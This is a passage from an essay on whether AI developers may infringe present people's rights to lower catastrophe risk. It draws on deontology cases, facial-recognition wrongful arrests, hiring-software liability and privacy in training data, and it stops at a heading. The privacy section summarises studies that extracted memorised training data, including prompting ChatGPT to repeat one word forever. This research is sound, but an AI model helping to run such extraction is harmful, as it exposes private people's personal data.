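# Whether AI developers may violate people's rights now to reduce the risk of catastrophe

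## The trade to be judged and the terms needed to judge it

AI systems already in use harm particular people. Police have arrested the wrong person after face-matching software returned the wrong name, employers and lenders have turned applicants away because of biased scores, and developers have gathered people's personal data without their consent. Some AI companies also warn that more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part or all of humanity, and they say that their own work makes such an event less likely. This raises the moral question of whether a company may infringe the rights of people alive today to lower the probability of a catastrophe.

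Moral philosophers have long debated similar questions, mostly using invented cases about surgeons, runaway trolleys and hidden bombs. Their work does not settle the question for AI companies, but it supplies the terms for discussing it, several of which have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

### Three trades that people confuse

In the most direct trade, a developer infringes people's rights as a means of reducing the risk. Suppose a developer copies private messages without permission to train a monitor that it could not build without them, and the monitor then detects AI systems giving help with biological weapons.

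In a second kind of trade, a firm sells a product that harms people and uses the resulting money or influence to reduce risk. It may spend part of the profit on safety research, or use the size it gains from the sales to press for stricter standards across the industry. The harm is less directly connected to the benefit than in the first kind of trade, and the case for the firm depends partly on whether it could have raised the same money without the harm.

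The third trade concerns attention. Legislators, journalists and foundations have limited time and money, and what they spend on extinction they cannot spend on wrongful arrests. Most of the public quarrel has been about this. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes two research communities in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms from present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and the loss of privacy. People in AI safety work mainly on the danger that AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control and perhaps exterminate humanity. On his reading of the literature, calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics: Jack Stilgoe complained that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, a 2023 *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about doomsday while AI poses risks today, and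 Meredith Whittaker dismissed the extinction risk as a ghost story. Häggström places his own work mostly on the safety side, which may have influenced his view that the quarrel is lopsided.

Many people worry about both present harms and future catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, considers the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than discrimination, but he also says that people must urgently confront discrimination. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue for present victims on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. They want policy to start from rights and documented harm, but they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

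It is also not clear that attention to one concern takes attention away from the other. Häggström cites two studies from 2023. Grunewald found that measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose over the rest of the year after a wave of publicity about extinction that spring. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI showed more support for tackling present harms. Both results are early, and the rise Grunewald found has too many other possible causes to prove much.

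Whatever the answer, it does not settle whether a company may infringe anyone's rights. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction instead of one on policing may have her priorities wrong, but she has not helped to arrest anybody. A firm that sells the software behind a wrongful arrest has at least some part in it. Constraints, the moral rules at issue here, govern what an agent does to people, so they bear directly on the trades in which a firm infringes rights itself or infringes them for money and influence, whereas the division of public attention is a matter of priorities.

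### What a right is, and what remains when someone overrides it

The rights at issue here are what philosophers call claims. A person has a claim against someone who owes *her* a duty to do something or refrain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of an employee's claim to wages, which comes from a contract and binds one employer. A child's claim against abuse needs no contract and binds everybody. Because the duty is owed to a particular person, someone whom a firm wrongs by causing her arrest has a complaint of her own, which the firm cannot answer merely by pointing out that the world as a whole has improved.

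To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so wrongly. The distinction comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights*, which illustrates it with an example. A child will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach belongs to you, and you keep it in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town and can't be reached. If passers-by break the box open and give the child the drug, they infringe your property rights. Thomson thinks they do nothing wrong, so they don't violate those rights.

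One might reply that in that case you had no right at all, or only a right that nobody break your box *when no child needs the drug*. On this view, careful enough wording makes every conflict of rights disappear. Thomson answers that the passers-by must afterwards at least offer to pay towards a new box and more of the drug, which is hard to explain if they acted against no right. Infringing a right creates a further duty, usually to compensate and perhaps to apologise. So even if an AI company could show that it acted permissibly, it would still owe something to the people whose rights it infringed.

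Rights also differ in how much it takes to override them, which Thomson calls their stringency. The child's need overrides your right not to have your box broken open, but it would not override your right to life if saving the child required killing you. The right not to be wrongfully arrested falls somewhere between these two, but there is no agreed scale for saying where.

### The surgeon

To show what a constraint is, philosophers most often use a case from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), which builds on earlier work by Philippa Foot. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he refuses. If the surgeon cuts him up anyway, one person dies and five live. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not do it.

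If they are right, there is a constraint against killing the young man. A constraint is a moral rule against treating a person in a certain way, even when that would do more good overall. McNaughton and Rawling add in *Deontological ethics* (2011) that such rules do not come from special relationships. The surgeon must spare the young man because he is a person, whether or not he is the surgeon's patient.

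Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, gives a harder version of the case, in which a colleague will kill two other people for their organs unless the surgeon kills his healthy patient. People who believe in constraints hold that the surgeon still may not kill, even though there would be fewer killings if he did. The verdict therefore can't rest only on a killing being a worse event than five deaths from organ failure. For Bruns, the defining feature of a constraint is that it forbids an act even when committing it once would prevent several more acts of the same kind. Many philosophers find this paradoxical, since whatever makes killing so bad would seem to make two killings worse than one. Defenders usually reply that each of us is responsible first for what we do ourselves, or that people have a lower standing if others may sacrifice them whenever doing so would save more people.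 Neither reply has settled the dispute. A similar puzzle arises when a firm says that a less careful rival would do more harm if the firm left the market.

Thomson also considers a version in which the surgeon caused the five patients' need for organs. Suppose he carelessly gave them the wrong drug, or even poisoned them on purpose and now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people. Thomson thinks he still may not kill the young man to save them. This version matters for AI because some developers are building the technology whose dangers they hope to reduce. If Thomson is right, helping to create a danger does not by itself give someone more license to harm bystanders in order to reduce it.

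### Three views of when a constraint gives way

Consequentialists deny that constraints are fundamental. They hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so the surgeon should operate if his choice really has no effects beyond one death and five rescues. They usually add that real choices have other effects. Patients who learned of the operation would avoid hospitals, for instance. Some consequentialists also count each infringed right as a bad outcome, but on this view the surgeon should still kill one patient when that would stop his colleague from killing two. Others judge an act by whether it follows the general rules with the best consequences, which brings them closer to the common verdict. Critics answer that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

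A consequentialist will not automatically side with the AI company, because consequentialism requires comparing the company's conduct with everything else it could do, including earning its money without getting anyone jailed. People can also fear extinction without being consequentialists. The opinion piece *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) treats human extinction as a real danger and names utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, as one of the things inside AI companies that could cause it.

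Absolutists, at the other end, hold that some constraints apply whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) connects this view with Kant, who endorsed the old saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. In most discussions the world's perishing is a figure of speech, but for a company that claims to reduce the risk of extinction it is close to literal, and absolutism is hardest to accept there. Absolutism is appealing because it gives potential victims real security, since no calculation, however clever, can remove their protection.

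Threshold deontology lies between them, holding that a constraint applies until the harm that breaking it would prevent is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with torture: one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but one may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. Some versions set the same threshold for all constraints, while others set a higher threshold for graver wrongs. Robert Nozick, who gave one of the best-known modern accounts of rights as limits on how others may pursue their goals, left open whether rights give way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". An AI company that accepts constraints but wants to justify infringing them will most naturally appeal to this kind of view.

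The surgeon's case has a famous counterpart that shows why the number of lives cannot be the whole story. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Thomson thinks that the bystander may turn it, though the numbers match the surgeon's exactly. Attempts to explain the difference rely on a few distinctions, which also bear on what AI companies do:

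- To do harm is to bring it about, whereas to allow harm is to fail to prevent it.
- A harm is a means if the plan works through it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan does not need it.
- Consent is a person's permission for an act that her right would otherwise rule out, so that within the limits of that permission the act no longer infringes the right.

### The example firm and its sum

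This example uses an invented firm and invented figures. The firm develops and sells two products. One is face-matching software for police forces, which compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a photo database and returns the most likely names. The other is a general AI model, which customers use for writing, programming and much else. From experience, the firm expects its face-matching software to lead to five wrongful arrests a year, but it cannot predict who will be wrongly arrested. Each year's profits pay for safety research that, the firm says, lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million.

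That is a very small change. If the probability of extinction were 5 per cent without a year's research, it would be 4.9999 per cent with it. To compare a small chance of a huge benefit with a near-certain small harm, economists and decision theorists use expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. With about 8 billion people alive, and counting only their lives, the sum for the firm's research is

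1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 lives = 8,000 lives.

The figure of 8,000 lives saved per year is an average over possibilities. Each year's research almost certainly makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but there is a tiny chance that it saves everyone.

The 8,000 expected lives seem to far outweigh the five wrongful arrests. Even if we count each arrest as being as bad as a death, the calculation favours the firm as long as its research lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 1.6 billion. No experiment could detect an effect of that size, or even of one in a million, on an event that has never happened, so a firm could excuse almost anything by claiming a reduction too small for anyone to check.

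Loi and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning presents personal judgements of probability as if they were measured frequencies, and that once future generations are counted, no harm to people living now can ever outweigh the expected benefit. The first objection is weaker than they suggest, because decision theory has long had room for personal degrees of belief and people often have nothing better to act on. But it does give a judge good reason to distrust a probability supplied by the party that benefits from it. The second is a fair objection to anyone who lets the calculation decide everything. Someone who believes in constraints can accept the arithmetic and deny that it settles what the firm may do, just as the surgeon can accept that killing the young man would save five people and still refuse to do it. People who believe in thresholds also disagree about whether a one-in-a-million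 chance of saving everyone can count towards a threshold in the way that 8,000 certain rescues would.

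## Who wrongs a person arrested or rejected because of an AI system's error

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused, and he left. Almost ten months later, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon for this at his home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The police had got his name from face recognition software. Dillon says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024, and Dillon sued on 10 June 2026.

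A person jailed because of an AI system's error has a complaint against somebody. But many people acted between the software's error and the jailing, and whether the company that made the software is among those who wronged him depends on what each party did.

### From a phone photo to a cell

The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July by Dillon's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the fullest account. It presents his side of the story, and the statements below about police conduct are allegations.

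The morning after the incident, an officer looked at the restaurant's surveillance footage and took two pictures of the screen with his phone. In them, the suspect's face is low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe police searched with these photos, when they could have exported a clean image from the video file.

The investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office put them through a face recognition program. These programs turn a face into a set of numbers called a template, compare it with the templates of stored photos, and score each pair for similarity. The investigator noted the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The score measures how alike two templates are, not the chance that Dillon was the man, and a stranger who resembles the culprit can score very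 high. The lawyers believe that the sergeant did not mention how many other people the search had returned, how they had scored, or that the result was only a lead.

The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything, said he had never been to the town, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, though she knew him as a regular customer. Nobody showed the girl the photographs.

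The day before the manager saw the photographs, the investigator had requested a check of the county's automatic licence plate readers, which had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident or the days before and after. According to the complaint, the investigator left this out when he applied for an arrest warrant in July 2024. He also left out Dillon's denial and scar, the poor quality of the photos, and the fact that Dillon, supposedly a regular at the restaurant, lived 300 miles away. He included the 93 per cent figure and presented the manager's choice as though it confirmed the software's match, and a judge signed the warrant.

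Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month, and he now avoids being friendly to children in public. Prosecutors dropped the case 59 days after the arrest. He says no police agency has apologised.

It is less clear whose software produced the match. The ACLU of Florida's original complaint, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), says that the match came from FACES, a database that the sheriff of Pinellas County runs for police across the state. FACES uses algorithms from the biometrics company Idemia, according to *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* in the trade publication Biometric Update. But in the amended complaint the lawyers dropped the Pinellas sheriff from the suit and referred only to "an FRT database", so we can't assume that Idemia's algorithm produced the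 match. Neither complaint names a software company as a defendant. Dillon is suing the city, the sheriff of Jacksonville and two officers.

### Why a match proves so little

Suppose a police database holds 10 million photos, and the software wrongly declares a match between two different people only once in a million comparisons. One search compares the suspect's picture with every photo in the database, so the expected number of wrong matches is

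10,000,000 photos × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false candidates per search.

If the culprit's photo is also in the database and the software finds it, the search returns eleven people, and one chosen at random has about a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit. If his photo is not there, the chance is zero, and the list may not show the police which is the case. Real systems do better than a random pick when the picture is good, because they tend to rank the right person near the top. The ranking is much less informative when the picture is a photo of a screen.

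Larger databases produce more false candidates. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so the same error rate of one in a million would give 38 or 39 false candidates. Clearview AI, a company that collects face photos from the internet and sells searches to the police, advertises more than 70 billion images, which would give 70,000. A search on that scale is useless without a far stricter cut-off for what counts as a match.

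The most common reasoning error is to treat a lineup as a check on the match, as police often do. The software picked Dillon because he looks like the man on the video, and the other five people are in the lineup because they look roughly like Dillon. A witness who remembers the culprit will therefore tend to choose Dillon whether or not he is guilty. Suppose she would pick him nine times in ten if he were guilty and eight times in ten if he were an innocent lookalike. Her choice then multiplies the odds of his guilt by only 9/8, which raises a 9 per cent chance to about 10. Independent evidence, such as where his truck was that day, can change that chance much more.

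Trained reviewers do not reliably catch the error either. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with other groups for an Ohio appeal, cites research by David White and colleagues in which people deciding which faces on a candidate list matched the search image were wrong half the time on average. It also quotes a former Detroit police chief's guess that facial recognition, used by itself, would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. The ACLU is a campaigning organisation and chooses its evidence accordingly, but its opponents largely agree on this point. Clearview tells police, in a notice on its results, to treat them as leads and verify them independently.

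Some people also run a higher risk than others. The brief relies on tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2019. According to a press report that the brief quotes, the worst algorithms misidentified Black and Asian people as much as 100 times as often as white men, though the gap varied with the software and the kind of search. In NIST's latest benchmarks, the top-ranked algorithms show very low differences between groups, according to Biometric Update, which is close to the industry. If so, police who still use a biased algorithm could have chosen a better one. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, but this alone does not show that the algorithms are to blame, because who gets arrested also depends on whom the police search for and whose photos are in the databases. Dillon is white, and an algorithm that treated every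 group alike would still produce the ten false candidates.

### Other arrests, and how many there are

In 2022 police near Atlanta stopped Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. A detective in Jefferson Parish had run an image of a man stealing handbags through Clearview's facial recognition software. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that, in an affidavit, the detective attributed the identification of Reid to "a credible source" and did not mention the software. Reid spent six days in jail. The sheriff's office later paid him $200,000 and admitted no fault.

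In Reno, the Peppermill casino's face recognition system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. A police officer arrested Killinger even though he carried a valid driving licence in his own name. The officer speculated that an accomplice at the licensing office had supplied it. A detective later compared body camera footage of the two men and saw that they were different people. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino has settled and that Killinger's lawyers have asked the court to hold the city liable without a trial. The casino's security director put the system's false alert rate at around 10 per cent. A former guard swore that it was nearer half, and that some false alerts had similarity scores of 100 per cent.

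The count of known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition comes mainly from the ACLU. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler, April 2026) lists fourteen people in the United States, the first of them Nijeer Parks, arrested in New Jersey in February 2019. At least seven of the arrests followed a lineup that the software had tainted. By June the count was fifteen, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put it at at least sixteen, according to *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, a summary of a Fox News report by the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy.

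That is about two a year, so the example firm's five is a pessimistic figure for one vendor. It is also a tiny fraction of all searches, since police run more than 8,000 a month on FACES alone. But the true number is almost certainly higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition, and a defendant who doesn't know it was used can't complain about it.

### The people closest to the arrest

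Police may lawfully arrest someone who turns out to be innocent if the evidence at the time was good enough. The arrest still seems to infringe a right of theirs, and they may be owed compensation, as the owner of Thomson's locked box was, but the police have not treated them with contempt. Dillon has a stronger complaint because he says the evidence was poor and the officer hid how poor it was.

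American courts have begun to accept that argument. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he reached his conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide the suit.

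If Dillon's account is right, the investigator wronged him most directly by swearing to a misleading application. The sergeant who passed on a bare "93% match" contributed, as did the police department, whose written policy classed such results as mere leads but did not specify what officers had to do before acting on one. The fault of the police does not by itself clear the vendor, because two parties can each be fully responsible for the same arrest.

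### Does the officer's decision clear the vendor?

The vendor has a serious defence. It sold a tool that produces leads, and an officer with training, legal duties and the power to do otherwise chose to treat a lead as proof. *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, argues that when a second person freely and deliberately brings about a harm, we normally trace the harm to that person and no further back. On this view, the vendor at most *enabled* the arrest, meaning that it supplied something another agent used to do harm, as a shop does when it sells a kitchen knife that is later used in a stabbing.

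In 2025 Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota after a Clearview search returned her name. According to her lawsuit, as summarised by Attack of the Fanboy, police in West Fargo saw the same match but didn't seek charges because nothing corroborated it, while police in neighbouring Fargo went ahead. If that is true, the match did not force the police to arrest her.

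But Hart and Honoré's principle applies to people who know what they are doing and intend the result. An officer who arrests a lookalike jails an innocent man by mistake, and the product's design often encourages that mistake. Someone who reads "93% match" as near-certainty has not knowingly accepted a 90 per cent risk of arresting the wrong person. So the more a vendor's design misleads users, the less the vendor can defend itself by saying that they were free to decide otherwise.

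Another reply is that the misconduct was foreseeable. Under American negligence law, as the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* summarises it, a careless party can still be liable after someone else's misconduct intervenes, if the likelihood of that misconduct is what made the first party careless. A caretaker who leaves a block of flats unlocked cannot shift the blame to a burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. After the cases of Reid, Killinger and the others, vendors of face-matching software know that some officers will skip the checks.

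A company does not necessarily wrong people by selling a product that it can foresee will lead to harm. Car makers can predict fairly accurately how many people drunk drivers will kill next year, but few of us think that they wrong the victims by selling cars. Whether a seller wrongs the victims depends on whether it left out a precaution that it could reasonably have taken. A car maker can do little about drunk driving without making the car worse for everyone else. A face-matching company has more options because it controls what appears on the officer's screen, who can log in, and which photos it will search.

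Complicity, by contrast, does not require the vendor to have caused the arrest. A person can be complicit in a wrong by knowingly contributing to it, even if it would have happened anyway, so the vendor cannot excuse itself by saying that a rival would have made the sale. Whether the vendor knows enough to be complicit is a harder question. When it signs a first contract, it knows only that some customer will probably arrest an innocent person, which is weak grounds for calling it an accomplice. This changes once it learns that a particular department has jailed someone on a match alone. In Reid's case, the sheriff's office had also obtained, and later withdrew, warrants against two other people over the same theft, again citing only "a credible source". A vendor that learned of this and renewed the contract on the same terms would know a good deal about what it was contributing to.

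Marketing matters too, because a company encourages the reliance it disclaims if its salespeople talk about solved cases and near-perfect accuracy while it warns in its contract that the results prove nothing. Clearview doesn't hide its warnings, and it would be unfair to say that it tells police to arrest people on a match. Yet Clearview searches led to the arrests of both Reid and Lipps, which the warnings were apparently meant to prevent.

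The officer's decision to arrest reduces the vendor's share of the blame, but the vendor is still partly to blame if it knows that customers skip the checks and could easily make them harder to skip.

### When the software does the rejecting

The defence can be even harder to make for hiring software. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

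Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the core of the suit to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Anti-discrimination law covers those to whom an employer delegates its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and screened out others, which would mean employers had delegated part of the decision to Workday. An employer who merely sorts names in a spreadsheet delegates nothing to the company that made the software. The judge rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it discriminated intentionally.

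In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged forty or over could join. She did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. She decided only that Workday, as a vendor, can't avoid the suit just by saying its customers are responsible.

The moral argument is similar to the legal one. If software rejects an application before any person reads it, no one's free decision comes between the vendor's software and the rejection. The employer shares the blame for choosing to work that way. But a rejected applicant is harder to identify as a victim than Dillon is. Nobody has a right to a particular job, only a right not to be denied it for reasons such as race or age, and an applicant can rarely tell from his own rejection whether that happened. Detecting a pattern takes data on thousands of applicants,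 and the vendor may be the only party that has it. The vendor therefore has a duty to check for discrimination, even though people disagree about which measure of fairness it should use.

### What a vendor would have to do

A face-matching vendor that wants to avoid wronging the person arrested should start with its software. For a database of 10 million photos, it could set the cut-off so that a false match occurs only once in 100 million comparisons, which would reduce the expected number of false candidates from ten per search to one in every ten searches. It could also refuse pictures in which the face is too small, too dark or turned too far away. With both steps, the police would miss some culprits whom a looser search would have found, and those culprits have victims too. The vendor could, with almost no drawback, stop showing similarity scores as percentages, or show the whole list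 of candidates so that no officer sees a single name and takes it for an answer.

Warnings are worth having, but they have achieved little on their own. Jacksonville Beach's policy described results as "strictly investigative leads", and the sheriff of Jacksonville has said he would throw out an officer who offered a face match as grounds for arrest. A useful warning would be specific about the mistake to avoid. For instance, it could explain to officers that a witness who picks the software's candidate from a lineup has not confirmed the match.

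Contracts can go further than warnings because a vendor can enforce them. Detroit, as part of its settlement with Robert Williams, one of the men it had wrongly arrested, no longer lets officers seek a warrant based on a face recognition match and a lineup alone. Indiana has put a similar rule into law. A vendor could demand the same of every customer, and could also require police to tell the judge that they used face recognition. The contract would also have to cover searches that customers run for others. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search for another force, and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Fargo's police had often asked West Fargo's to use its Clearview licence. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail after a bank's investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national mailing list and somebody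 on it ran a search. The police never found out who ran the search or how it was done.

A vendor can audit its product by logging each search, recording on whose behalf the customer ran it, and asking afterwards whether police made an arrest and whether the charges held up. Without such records, it cannot know how often police jail the wrong person because of its product, and a company that avoids finding out cannot use ignorance as an excuse. Dillon's lawyers first alleged, "on information and belief," that the Pinellas sheriff ran no internal audits of FACES. They did not repeat this allegation after dropping the sheriff from the suit.

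Finally, a vendor has to be willing to lose customers. If a department arrests someone on a match alone, the vendor should suspend the department's access until it changes its procedures, and end the contract if it won't. The department may then buy from a less careful vendor. That is a reason to want legislation, but it does not make the first vendor responsible for what its replacement does.

Suppose the example firm did all of this, and its expected wrongful arrests fell from five a year to one. It could then say of the remaining arrest roughly what a car maker says of a crash, though it should still help to compensate the person arrested. If it keeps the cheaper arrangement instead, four people a year go to jail because of the firm's choice, and the officers' freedom to decide otherwise does not adequately justify that choice to them.

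### Whose trade is it?

Most police face matching comes from companies such as Idemia and Clearview, which sell identification systems and don't claim to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which defend their business partly by saying it makes a catastrophe less likely, mainly sell general-purpose models. The example firm both sells identification and claims to reduce the risk of catastrophe. This makes the trade between people's rights and lower risk easier to examine, but also more direct than in any of these lawsuits.

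Nobody can defend Dillon's arrest as necessary for a safer future, because no safety research came of it. Critics also can't blame it on a developer that had no part in it merely because that developer works in AI too. A developer is responsible for what its own products do and enable. If another company builds a developer's model into software for screening job applicants, the developer is one step further removed from the applicants than Workday is, but the same questions apply: what it knows about the use, what it could do to limit it, and whether it would cut the customer off. A developer affects people much more directly when it gathers their personal data to train the model, because it makes that decision itself, with no police officer or employer in between.

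## Whether collecting personal data for training violates a right to privacy

Developers train general AI models largely on text and pictures that they copy from public websites, including people's names, opinions, family photographs and medical histories. Hardly any developer asks these people first, and most of them never find out. It is harder to say whether this infringes a right than it was for Dillon's arrest, because philosophers disagree about what a right to privacy protects. "Collecting data for training" also covers several different acts, and a person may have a strong claim against one and almost none against another.

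Suppose a nurse posted under her own name in 2014 on a public forum for people with depression. She described her medication and a week in hospital, and mentioned the town where she worked. Ten years later, the example firm's software reaches the forum while collecting training data for its general model.

### What happens to the nurse's post

The firm's crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies the post, and the firm stores it with billions of other pages. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. If somebody later asks the trained model about the nurse, it may infer something new about her from scraps of other information or reproduce what she wrote.

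Defenders of AI companies often say that a trained model contains only general patterns, and critics often say that it is a vast store of copies. A short calculation shows why neither is right. Take a passage of fifty words from the post, and suppose that a user types in the sentence before it. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.5, the chance that it produces the whole passage is

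0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000.

If a language model gives each correct word a probability of 0.99, its chance of reproducing a 50-word passage exactly is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The model can therefore readily reproduce the few texts it has memorised, which tend to be those that appeared many times in the training data. It almost never reproduces most other texts in full.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU countries, similarly warns in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model wasn't designed to reveal it. A developer that calls its model anonymous must show that the chance of getting personal data out is insignificant for every person in the training set.

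### Evidence that models give data back

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate 600,000 passages. They selected 1,800 that showed statistical signs of memorisation and checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. They found 604 word-for-word copies, of which 46 named individuals outside news stories and 16 gave a private person's contact details. Because the team selected passages that looked memorised, this one-third rate does not apply to the model's ordinary output.

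In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as a helpful assistant and which rarely recited training data in normal use. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of which matched web pages word for word. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. About 17 per cent of the outputs they sampled contained memorised personal information.

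Both models are old, and developers can now remove duplicates from training data and filter a model's output. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how often a current model repeats a private person's details to an ordinary user. But they do show that some personal data can survive training, and the second shows that a model can retain such data even if it doesn't reveal it in normal use.

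A model can infer facts about a person that it never memorised. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave language models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for facts such as each person's location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. For instance, someone who complains of waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual manoeuvre. Even if the firm left the nurse's post out of its training data, a user could still paste it into the model and ask who wrote it.

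### Four accounts of what privacy protects

Thomson argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that there is no single right to privacy, only a cluster of rights that we already have over our property and our bodies. If you own a watch, for instance, you have a right that nobody take it without your permission and, in Thomson's view, that nobody look at it without your permission either, though you tacitly let people look by wearing it in the street. Notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College draw out a distinction in the paper between rights that limit how others may *acquire* information and rights that limit how they may *use* it. The nurse let everyone read her post, so the firm infringes no right of hers merely by acquiring it. If it had bought a stolen copy of her hospital file, it would have exploited the thief's infringement of her rights.

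Critics think that Thomson leaves out what makes privacy matter. In *The right to privacy unveiled*, the philosopher Samuel Rickless reports that many of them, perhaps most, regard privacy as a right of control and a form of personal autonomy. On this account, the firm infringes the nurse's right early on, because even if she deletes her post from the forum, she can't delete the firm's copy, let alone whatever the parameters have absorbed. But people often lose control over information about themselves without anyone wronging them. If you tell a neighbour that you are ill, you can't make him forget it, and he doesn't need your permission to remember it.

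On a third account, people lose privacy only when someone gets access to the information. Kevin Macnish defends it in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018) with the example of a diary left in a café. Its owner returns half an hour later to find a stranger holding it, but the stranger hasn't read it. The owner lost control of the diary but lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, the firm can copy, store and train on the nurse's post without diminishing her privacy, as long as no employee reads it. She loses privacy when a user reads it in an answer. Software that scans users' conversations for dangerous misuse would also not diminish their privacy until it passed a conversation to a human reviewer.

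I don't think the access account is complete. Suppose an employer's software queries the model about the nurse, receives the answer that she has probably had depression, and rejects her application before anyone sees it. No human has learned anything about her. A defender of the account could reply that the wrong here is discrimination rather than a violation of privacy, and that is partly right. But it seems odd to say that her privacy would have suffered if a clerk had glanced at the answer and forgotten it, and not when a program used it to reject her.

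Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) starts from a setting's norms about what kind of information may be shared, about whom, by whom, with whom, and on what terms. A doctor, for example, may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's boss. The nurse wrote for people with the same illness as hers. When the firm moves her words into a commercial product that answers questions from anyone, both the recipients and the terms change. The weakness of this account is that AI training is too new to have settled norms. If people's expectations follow what companies do, a company can make a practice acceptable by doing it for long enough. Nissenbaum tries to prevent this by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting as well as the old one did. If the new flow leads ill people to stop writing on a forum where they support each other,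 it plainly serves the forum's purpose less well.

For a post that its author made public, the four accounts give roughly these answers to the question whether a step infringes her right to privacy:

| Step | Thomson's cluster | Control | Access | Norms of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | No | Yes | No, unless someone reads it | Depends on the purpose |
| Storing | No | Yes | No, unless it leaks | Depends on the purpose |
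| Training | Only if she has a right over its use | Yes | No | Probably, for a health forum |
| Inferring a new fact | Doubtful | Yes | Once a person learns it | Often |
| Reproducing it in an answer | Only if she has a right over its use | Yes | Yes | Usually |

### "It was already public"

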